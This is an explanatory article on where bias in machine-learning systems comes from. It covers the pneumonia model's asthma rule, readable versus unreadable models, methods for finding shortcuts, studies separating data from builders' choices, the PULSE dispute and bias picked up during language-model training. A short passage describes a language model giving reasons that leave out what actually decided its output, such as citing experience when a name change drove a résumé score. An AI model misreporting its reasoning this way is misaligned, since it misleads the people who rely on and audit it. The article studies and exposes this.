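Disclosure can fix opacity that comes from secrecy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, for example, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if it weren't a trade secret. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning from failures. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders have no way to find out why.

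Disclosure helps less when people lack technical knowledge. A rejected applicant who receives a hiring model's code is probably no better off unless a regulator, journalist or expert witness can read it for them.

Publishing a very large model does little to explain its answers. Some companies let anyone download all the weights of their language models, but an engineer who looks through those billions of numbers will not find the reason for an answer. A law requiring companies to publish their models would therefore work well for something like COMPAS but badly for a large neural network. Publishing the training data and the builders' choices is more useful, because outsiders can examine those even when they can't interpret the model.

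### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes its data with a newer method.

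Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset, a network rated a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, did so 77% of the time. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced if-then rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

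Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. According to slides by Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, people with asthma also often seek care sooner. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was therefore true of the records, but following it could have killed people.

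Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma catch pneumonia and go to intensive care, and 50 of them die. If they had stayed at home, 250 would have died. Among other pneumonia patients, 110 in 1,000 die. A model trained on these patients' records will put the risk at 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If the hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%, it will send the patients with asthma home, and 200 more of them will die. The usual test on held-back records would not reveal this error, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

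The error was using outcomes under one treatment policy to choose a different policy. The records were accurate, and nobody involved was prejudiced. In later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the same model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under normal care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

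In the rule-based model, the asthma rule was a single line. In the logistic regression, asthma had one negative weight, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number. A neural network has no single rule or weight for asthma that researchers could inspect or change. The asthma feature feeds into many units, which combine it with other features, so its effect can differ from patient to patient.

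Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the rule too, though Caruana wrote only "probably" in his 2017 slides. They inferred this from the other models, and the article doesn't demonstrate it. Someone could have checked by running a network on the same patient records twice, once with asthma and once without.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without those patients. They rejected the networks because they feared the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead and accepted the loss of accuracy.

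For their own model, Caruana and colleagues used a method that keeps the effect of each feature separate. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at to see how the risk changes with a feature such as age or temperature. A few terms cover pairs of features, and the researchers displayed these terms as coloured maps. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees.

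The new model learned the asthma rule again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients also did better because they received earlier and more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. Another curve showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had treated such rates as normal and entered zero.

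Being able to read a curve doesn't explain its shape, though. The predicted risk of death jumps at around 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues could suggest reasons, such as retirement or a change in how doctors treat very old patients, but they couldn't rule out a fault in the model. Recognising the asthma rule as dangerous took medical knowledge that wasn't in the model.

A model can also be too long for anyone to read, even if each line is readable. The researchers used the same method to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, from 3,956 features. That model was about as accurate as the best unreadable one, but it had more than 4,000 terms. The article presents only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

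### Reading a model or testing it

Rudin concludes from cases like this that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. She rejects the usual objection that such models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data made up of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates to COMPAS. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

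A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The result is a machine-learning model, although it looks like a rule of thumb. Its rules explicitly treat young men differently from young women. A court might object to that difference, but it could see it by reading the rules.

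Rudin also distrusts the common compromise of building a second, simpler model to explain an unreadable one. If the explanation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may rely on different features from those the model uses.

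Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake. It approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the apparent effect of race may have come from the approximation. This is a serious objection to ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works, but COMPAS could still be biased, because a score that never uses race can disadvantage a group through proxies.

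Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid an unreadable model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are much less worried about unreadable models, because they compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why they rejected an applicant, or may not know. Investigators can rerun a model with one fact changed, as Kim and Eisler also argue. They can also look up exactly which outcome it was trained to predict, while a manager's idea of "good workers" can't be checked this way.

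Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that does the training from the model it produces. An investigator who has the training data can retrain the model with a different outcome or different features and see how the gap between groups changes. For police recruits, for example, the investigator could replace the number of arrests with a measure of how well officers get on with the community. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to divide a disparity into parts due to the choice of outcome, the choice of features and the training procedure. The remainder reflects differences that exist outside the model. An investigator could also catch a company that had deliberately trained its model badly by training a more accurate one on the same data.

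All of this depends on the company keeping its data and records and handing them over. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that without rules requiring companies to do so, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now.

Two of their claims are too strong. They write that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. That is true of programs in general, but anyone can work out what the three arrest rules will predict for a given defendant. They also describe the finished model as, in some sense, the inevitable result of the data, outcome and features that people chose. But in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, networks with the same data and design behaved differently on unfamiliar images when only the random starting numbers changed. An investigator therefore has to test the model the company actually used, as well as examine the choices behind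 it.

Changing one feature at a time would have exposed the asthma rule, and with 46 features that takes little work. Testing combinations is much harder, because there are 1,035 pairs of features and 15,180 groups of three, and a doctor would have to judge whether each effect made sense. With a photograph, there is no ready list of features to change. Testing works best when the investigator already suspects a problem, such as discrimination by race, while reading what the model has learned can reveal one that nobody suspected.

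Reading the three arrest rules does not show how often they are wrong about young men or about Black defendants, so someone still has to compare predictions with outcomes for each group. Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to medical images. A readable model might well expose a network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, one of Rudin's examples, but it is less clear how it would expose reliance on signs of a patient's sex that no doctor can see. Rudin's weaker rule would impose little burden on parole, credit and similar decisions based on a short list of facts, and it seems hard to argue against in those cases. Investigators mostly have to rely on testing when a model uses images or free text.

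### Finding shortcuts in unreadable models

Testing has become more systematic, and some new methods can suggest possible shortcuts as well as check for them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. In its main experiment, the models read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, though this doesn't establish that a model relies on the word.

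To find out what the models did rely on, the researchers had a language model read examples without their labels and propose patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text. They kept patterns that were associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern but keep the meaning, and measured whether the classifier became less likely to give the associated label.

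A classifier called BERT relied on nine of the ten selected patterns, and a similar one called RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern had one of the strongest associations, raising the odds of a contradiction tenfold. An audit that only looked for correlations in the data would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on it.

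Ravuru and Srivastava also tested two classifiers that detect toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns they found included words for demographic groups, and removing patterns together showed that both classifiers relied on all ten. Such a classifier may flag a harmless comment because it mentions a religion or a race. Without access to the dataset's records of demographic groups, the method found words for six of the eight groups recorded, but missed men and women. When the researchers used nine of the patterns to balance the data and retrained BERT's final layer, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59% to 72%.

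These results are good, but BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than the models in today's chatbots. The method also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a yes-or-no test, such as a general tone. A rewritten sentence may also differ in more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 rewrites, six no longer had the correct label.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look inside finished image models instead. One of their networks was trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The researchers divided the network's internal activity into components, some responding to birds and others to scenery. For each mistake, they calculated which components would have to grow or shrink to correct it. If the network had called a landbird a waterbird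 because of the sea behind it, the correction would weaken the component for sea.

Suppressing the most suspicious components raised accuracy for the group the network classified least accurately by up to 17.9 percentage points, without retraining. In a network that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the gain was up to 10.4 points. But the components there correlated only weakly with gender, the known shortcut, at 0.4 or less. So the researchers made this network fairer without being able to say exactly what they had suppressed.

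Another method works on cues that people can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, rank the regions of an image by their importance to a diagnostic network and compare the ranking with that of a network trained to identify, for example, the patient's sex. If the two rankings agree more than they do for a diagnostic network trained on balanced data, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut. Investigators must already suspect that sex matters and have it recorded for each patient, and the method shows them where the cue is but not what it is.

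Researchers would ideally trace a language model's answer back through its network. Many had given up on reading individual neurons, the network's basic units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe the first network's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the neurons themselves give an equally sparse description, and uses them to trace how a model arrives at its outputs.

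That finding matters for Rudin's objection because neurons are part of the original model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that only approximates the original, so explanations based on it can be unfaithful in the way Rudin describes. Still, a short list of active neurons isn't an explanation until somebody works out what each one responds to and whether the model should be using it.

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier, but the answer is more text from the same model, and it can sound convincing without describing what determined the decision. Changing the input is one way to check. If a model scores a résumé lower when only the applicant's name changes, but justifies both scores by the applicant's experience, its stated reasons leave out the effect of the name. People's explanations can be unreliable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite psychological research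 in which people made up reasons for their choices afterwards without realising it.

Builders don't always use these methods. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed research published between 2010 and 2024 and found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither tested for shortcuts nor reported any. Some of those models may well contain unnoticed shortcuts that an ordinary test would reveal.

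## Whether data or builders matter more

Examining a biased system rarely shows whether the bias came from the data or the builders, so the builders can blame the data when critics blame them. An experiment can vary one and keep the other the same. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) by giving about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job but different data.

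### An experiment with 400 engineers

Each engineer wrote a program to predict adults' scores on a maths test from biographical facts of the kind found in a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an international OECD survey of adult skills. Everyone surveyed had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions against real results.

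Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, although 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

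| Training data | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

The experiment's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), calls the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience". The sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, and the selection worked against women.

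Suppose, for example, that half of all men and half of all women score 300 and the rest score 240, so both groups average 270. If a sample includes all the high-scoring men but only half of the low-scoring ones, its male average will be 280. If it also includes all the low-scoring women but only half of the high-scoring ones, its female average will be 260. A model trained on this sample will learn a 20-point gap that does not exist, although every score in the sample is correct. An engineer who knew how the sample came about could correct it by counting each low-scoring man and each high-scoring woman twice. The paper on correcting skewed samples explained similar methods.

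The engineers earned rewards for accuracy on a representative group of people, so even those with skewed data had a reason to predict women's scores correctly. The researchers also varied the rewards at random. Students, for example, faced a higher or lower threshold for passing and could earn more or less extra credit.

The researchers tested for discrimination directly by including candidates who were identical except for gender. The engineers also took an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers, a timed sorting task.

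### What changed the predictions

Most of the bias came from the skewed data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased predictions, but a third of that benefit came from the engineers spending more hours on their programs and responding more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that they worked longer because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. The one-third estimate is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers assigned data and rewards at random but let the engineers decide how long to work.

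The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased programs. That counts against a simple form of the argument about blind spots, in which a woman would be quicker to notice a sample that understates women's ability. The evidence about race is weaker because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or around 20 people spread over four groups. Researchers also can't assign gender or race at random, so the engineers they compared may have differed in training or experience.

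The engineers' gender did matter in another way. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's programs were about equally accurate but made unrelated ones. Averaging predictions therefore helped more across genders. If two programs' errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the errors of their average have variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two predictions removes a quarter of the variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and half if the errors are uncorrelated. This supports mixed teams, but on narrower grounds than the usual argument for them. The researchers combined predictions from people who had worked separately. A company would have to do the same to be sure of the benefit, since colleagues who write one program together may persuade each other to make the same mistakes.

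The reminder made predictions more accurate without doing much about bias. Apart from differences between people that no program could predict, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance.

Suppose the programs underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops to 10² + 15² = 325. A company that tracked only accuracy would think the reminder had worked, even though the programs still underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average.

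Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced the bias in their programs. But most of those given the paper did not follow the advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

### What the experiment left out

The experiment is the most direct comparison of data and builders, but it is a single study. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting. Their full manuscript dates from June 2020, and Cowgill's CV (2026) lists only a short version in the 2020 conference proceedings. No replication seems to have followed.

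The researchers tested only one kind of biased data, a sample in which the mix of people was wrong but their scores were sound. An engineer can correct for having too few women by giving more weight to the women in the sample, but reweighting can't make a supervisor's prejudiced ratings fair.

How much the data mattered also depended on how skewed they were. If the researchers had left out only a few high-scoring women, representative data would have made less difference, and the differences between engineers might have looked large by comparison. The finding "mostly caused by biased data" therefore describes this sample and these engineers, and it can't be used to estimate what share of the bias in hiring software or chatbots comes from data.

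The engineers also had little freedom to introduce bias. They couldn't choose what to predict, and a programmer who deliberately marked women down would have lost accuracy, and therefore a grade or a bonus. So the experiment tested whether engineers' prejudices and blind spots matter when someone else sets a fair target and checks the results against it. It did not test whether institutions choose harmful goals or companies slant their systems on purpose.

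In the experiment, the researchers chose the target and the data. In a company, a manager, a client or the engineers would do that, all builders in the broad sense. A manager could reasonably conclude from the experiment that money spent on a representative sample does more good than a reminder to staff, but then the biggest reduction in bias would come from a builder's decision.

### A health algorithm with a different label

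The most influential study of a biased algorithm in medicine raises the same difficulty. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

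The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. It did not use race. A score in the top 3% automatically marked a patient for the programme, and doctors decided whether to enrol other patients above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white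 patient to get the same score, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

The researchers estimated the effect on admissions by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those admitted automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are the study's best-known figures, but they do not describe the effect of a new model, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no software could know in advance.

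To find out what a different label would do, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's records and changed only the outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model considered most at risk, using records they had kept out of training:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
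|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also selected patients who accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have had a reason to keep predicting cost.

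The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then kept the features and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

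Critics who blame the data can point to the spending records. Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, and a model that accurately learned from their insurance claims reproduced the disparity. If equally sick patients had received equal care, cost would have been a much fairer measure of need. The problem persisted in the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, so more records of the same kind would not have solved it.

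Critics who blame the builders can cite the choice of label, which is what a model is trained to predict. The manufacturer chose cost, and a different choice removed most of the disparity without changing the data on hospitals' past spending. The tax-audit simulations had a similar result.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the problem as one of both data and builders' decisions. They call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a predictive algorithm, but they also write that the remedy is to "change the data we feed the algorithm". These statements are consistent because the label is part of the data and developers choose it.

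Nothing in the study suggests that the manufacturer was prejudiced. Obermeyer and colleagues consider its choice reasonable because the programmes were partly meant to reduce costs, and because non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar algorithms. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* also describes past spending as a common benchmark for medical need. The case mainly supports the view that institutional goals can disadvantage a group. The manufacturer may also have had a blind spot, since it confirmed the disparity with its own records once outsiders had pointed it out.

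Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they made many of the final decisions. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

### The dispute over PULSE

Yann LeCun's remark about biased data started a public argument over whether data or builders matter more. Researchers at Duke University developed PULSE, the tool that had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. They included Cynthia Rudin, the critic of unreadable models.

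As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain in *PULSE*, the tool does not recover lost detail from a blurred picture. It searches through the faces that another model, StyleGAN, is able to generate, and looks for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. If *I* is a candidate face, *B* is the blurred picture and DS is the shrinking operation, PULSE tries to make

‖DS(*I*) − *B*‖

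as small as possible. Many different faces can pass this test. Which one the user sees depends on the faces StyleGAN tends to produce and on how PULSE searches among them.

StyleGAN had learned from photographs on Flickr, mostly of white people, and LeCun blamed those photographs for the result. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, objected: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, LeCun replied that bias could also come from the features, the model's architecture, the objective or the way people use the system, but maintained that the data were to blame in this case. He argued that modern networks learn their own features from raw images, so engineers have fewer opportunities to build in a bias by hand.

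Gebru's objection went beyond the choice of algorithm. In a conference tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, Gebru said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math" and that it is also about society. LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one model produced white faces, while Gebru was talking about why AI systems harm people and what engineers should do about it.

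The narrower question, about the model, can be tested experimentally. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested PULSE on blurred pictures of cats and dogs. When dogs made up 80% of the training pictures, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. When cats made up 80%, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs. LeCun had predicted the same effect for faces if the training pictures came from Senegal.

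However, Jalal and colleagues also ran a different algorithm on the same unbalanced data, and it made about as many errors on dogs as on cats. Their explanation starts from the fact that a blurred picture leaves room for doubt. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a certain kind of blur is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a picture shows a dog is

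(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

Of 90 pictures with this blur, 60 will be dogs and 30 will be cats. An algorithm that always chooses the likelier animal will draw 90 dogs. It will be right 60 times, which is the best anyone can do, and wrong about every cat. PULSE's errors were lopsided in the same way, though it does not follow exactly this rule.

The alternative, posterior sampling, draws an animal at random according to the probabilities. It will draw a dog two thirds of the time, turning 20 of the 30 cats into dogs and 20 of the 60 dogs into cats. Both errors are now equally common, but only 50 pictures come out right instead of 60. Each cat still has a two-thirds chance of coming out wrong, compared with one third for each dog. To equalise those chances, Jalal and colleagues would also reweight the training data so that cats and dogs count equally.

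LeCun was therefore right that different pictures would have changed which animal suffered most of the errors, and the critics were right that a different algorithm would have spread the errors more evenly with the same pictures. Menon and colleagues reached a similar view of their own tool, PULSE. In a section on bias added after the dispute, they reported that 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white, but also named the restrictions on PULSE's search as another possible source of bias.

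LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. One researcher answered that this too would be an algorithmic choice. Balancing the examples also requires someone to decide what the categories are, which is easy for cats and dogs but not for people. Suppose a tool is tested on white, South Asian and East Asian faces, and turns 70% of the faces in each group into faces of the same group. It also turns 10% of South Asian faces into East Asian ones, and 10% of East Asian faces into South Asian ones. The tool treats the three groups equally. But if South and East Asians count as one group, 80% of Asian faces come out Asian and only 70% of white faces come out white.

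Jalal and colleagues proved that no algorithm can equalise these rates under both groupings unless South Asian and East Asian faces can be told apart perfectly in the blurred pictures. An engineer who only wants to balance the data still has to decide which groups should be equal.

### Why the answer depends on what stays the same

Several of LeCun's critics argued that blaming the data excuses designers too easily. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, wrote that doing so shifts responsibility away from the person who should be examining a system's hidden assumptions. People choose datasets and labels, so one could attribute all biased data to builders.

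Taken that far, the argument makes the builder explanation true by definition. It also hides how much builders' choices differ. The health software's manufacturer could have built a better label with its existing model and records. The makers of PULSE could have searched differently or warned users sooner, but to get more varied faces they would have needed another face generator or the means to train one. Developers who need billions of words of ordinary text can filter it, but they can't obtain a version written in a society without stereotypes. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment could not choose their data. The fewer alternatives builders have, the more the state of the world explains the result, even though someone still decided to build the system.

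Comparing the effects of data and builders also requires stating what each study varied. Cowgill and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the sample, so most of the difference they found came from the sample. Their result is consistent with that of Obermeyer and colleagues, who used the same records but varied the label, so the difference they found came from the decision about which label to use.

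A different experiment with the same engineers could reverse the first result. Suppose they all received representative data, but some chose to measure mathematical ability by test scores and others by salaries in technical jobs. If employers underpaid women, the programs trained on salaries would underrate them. The engineers' choices would then explain all the variation in bias between programs, even though discrimination would have shaped the salary records as much as it shaped the hospital's spending.

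Whether data or builders matter more in practice depends on who is asking. An engineer who has to work with a given dataset can mostly influence the training method and the checks. A manager can pay for a better sample or change the label, which had the larger effects in these studies. A regulator could require a manufacturer to report how its selections would change under other reasonable labels, though it can't change what hospitals spent on Black patients in the past.

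## Where in training language models acquire bias

Researchers can separate the effects of data and builders more easily in language models than in hospital software, because developers train language models in stages. If a company releases both the base model, which has only been pre-trained, and the finished model, researchers can give both the same test. A bias already present in the base model probably came from the corpus, while a bias found only in the finished model suggests that the developers' later choices introduced it.

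This comparison identifies the stage at which a bias appears, which isn't quite the same as its cause, because developers also select the corpus and much of post-training consists of giving the model more data. Base models are also hard to question because they continue a text instead of answering it, so a questionnaire may miss a preference that a base model has absorbed.

### Preferences between countries

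Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Three of the models came from Western companies (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They used 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. They filled in the names from a list of eight countries, which form 28 pairs, and asked the model which country had acted more justifiably.

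They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. The answers reversed like this in at least 70% of model-language combinations for only 31 scenarios, so the main results use those 31. A looser threshold, which kept 75 scenarios, gave effects in the same directions.

Bladon and Bent measured preferences in log-odds. For a dispute involving China, the score is

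log P(China) − log P(other country),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91. That is like going from a 46% chance of siding with China to a 95% chance, and the odds rise about 21-fold.

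Qwen's preference persisted in several checks. When Bladon and Bent told the model to answer as neutrally as possible, more than half of the preference remained. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. But the preference was much weaker, at +0.84, when the model explained its reasoning before choosing.

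The other Chinese models changed less:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their maker's side, if we loosely count moving against China as moving towards the West. The post-trained model from Mistral, a French company, disfavoured France when prompted in English and favoured it only when prompted in French.

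The evidence for a general pattern is thin. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split of at least six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (*p* = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each change gives *p* = 0.032, but it includes GLM, whose base model, unlike the others, had strong preferences between countries, which weakened after post-training. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained this "base" model on some instruction-style data. Without GLM, five of the six remaining models moved towards their maker's side, and *p* rises to 0.22. The score for Mistral's base model is also unreliable, because the model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

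The evidence that post-training created the preference is much stronger for Qwen, since its base model put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers and still showed no preference. Even so, Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training was responsible, or whether Alibaba intended the change. A company might change how a model judges countries as a side effect of training it to be helpful or to refuse certain requests.

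Pre-training can also create a preference of this kind. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that training datasets contain news scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. They then gave an open model additional pre-training on such material and report that its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive. This is direct evidence that a corpus can slant a model, although concentrated state media may have a larger effect than the same articles scattered through an ordinary corpus. The title of Bladon and Bent's paper is therefore too sweeping, even if it is right about Qwen.

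### Stereotypes appear early in pre-training

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about social stereotypes. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints and training data.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They calculated the probability the model assigns each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In principle, a model with no stereotypes would score 50%.

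On one set of 1,677 pairs, the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, started at 46.1%. It reached 54.9% after 10,000 training steps and 58.1% after 130,000, which is 6.82% of pre-training. Its score was 59.7% both at the end of pre-training and after all of post-training, though the scores for some categories changed in between. The score for race fell from 59.5% to 56.3%, and the score for physical appearance rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, a change of only six pairs out of 72.

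The untrained model's score shows that 50% isn't a reliable neutral point. An untrained model can't have stereotypes, so its score of 46.1% presumably reflects the wording of the sentences. For religion, the model scored only 21% before pre-training and 43% after. If 50% were neutral, 43% would count as a preference against stereotypes, even though the score had doubled. Changes in these scores are therefore easier to interpret than their levels.

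Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word patterns, and learning frequent word patterns is how a model learns language at all. This extends the earlier findings on word embeddings to the course of training. To test it, they measured how often the words in each pair occur within 40 words of each other in samples of the models' own training text, using pointwise mutual information:

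PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) P(*v*))].

Suppose "Italy" occurs near "lazy" four times as often as expected by chance, and near "diligent" exactly as often as expected. The PMI is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, a difference of 2 in favour of the stereotype. After allowing for word frequency and sentence length, such differences had no positive correlation with the model's preference between the sentences before training, but a clear one from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. The correlation rose while the models were rapidly getting better at predicting text, and post-training largely preserved it.

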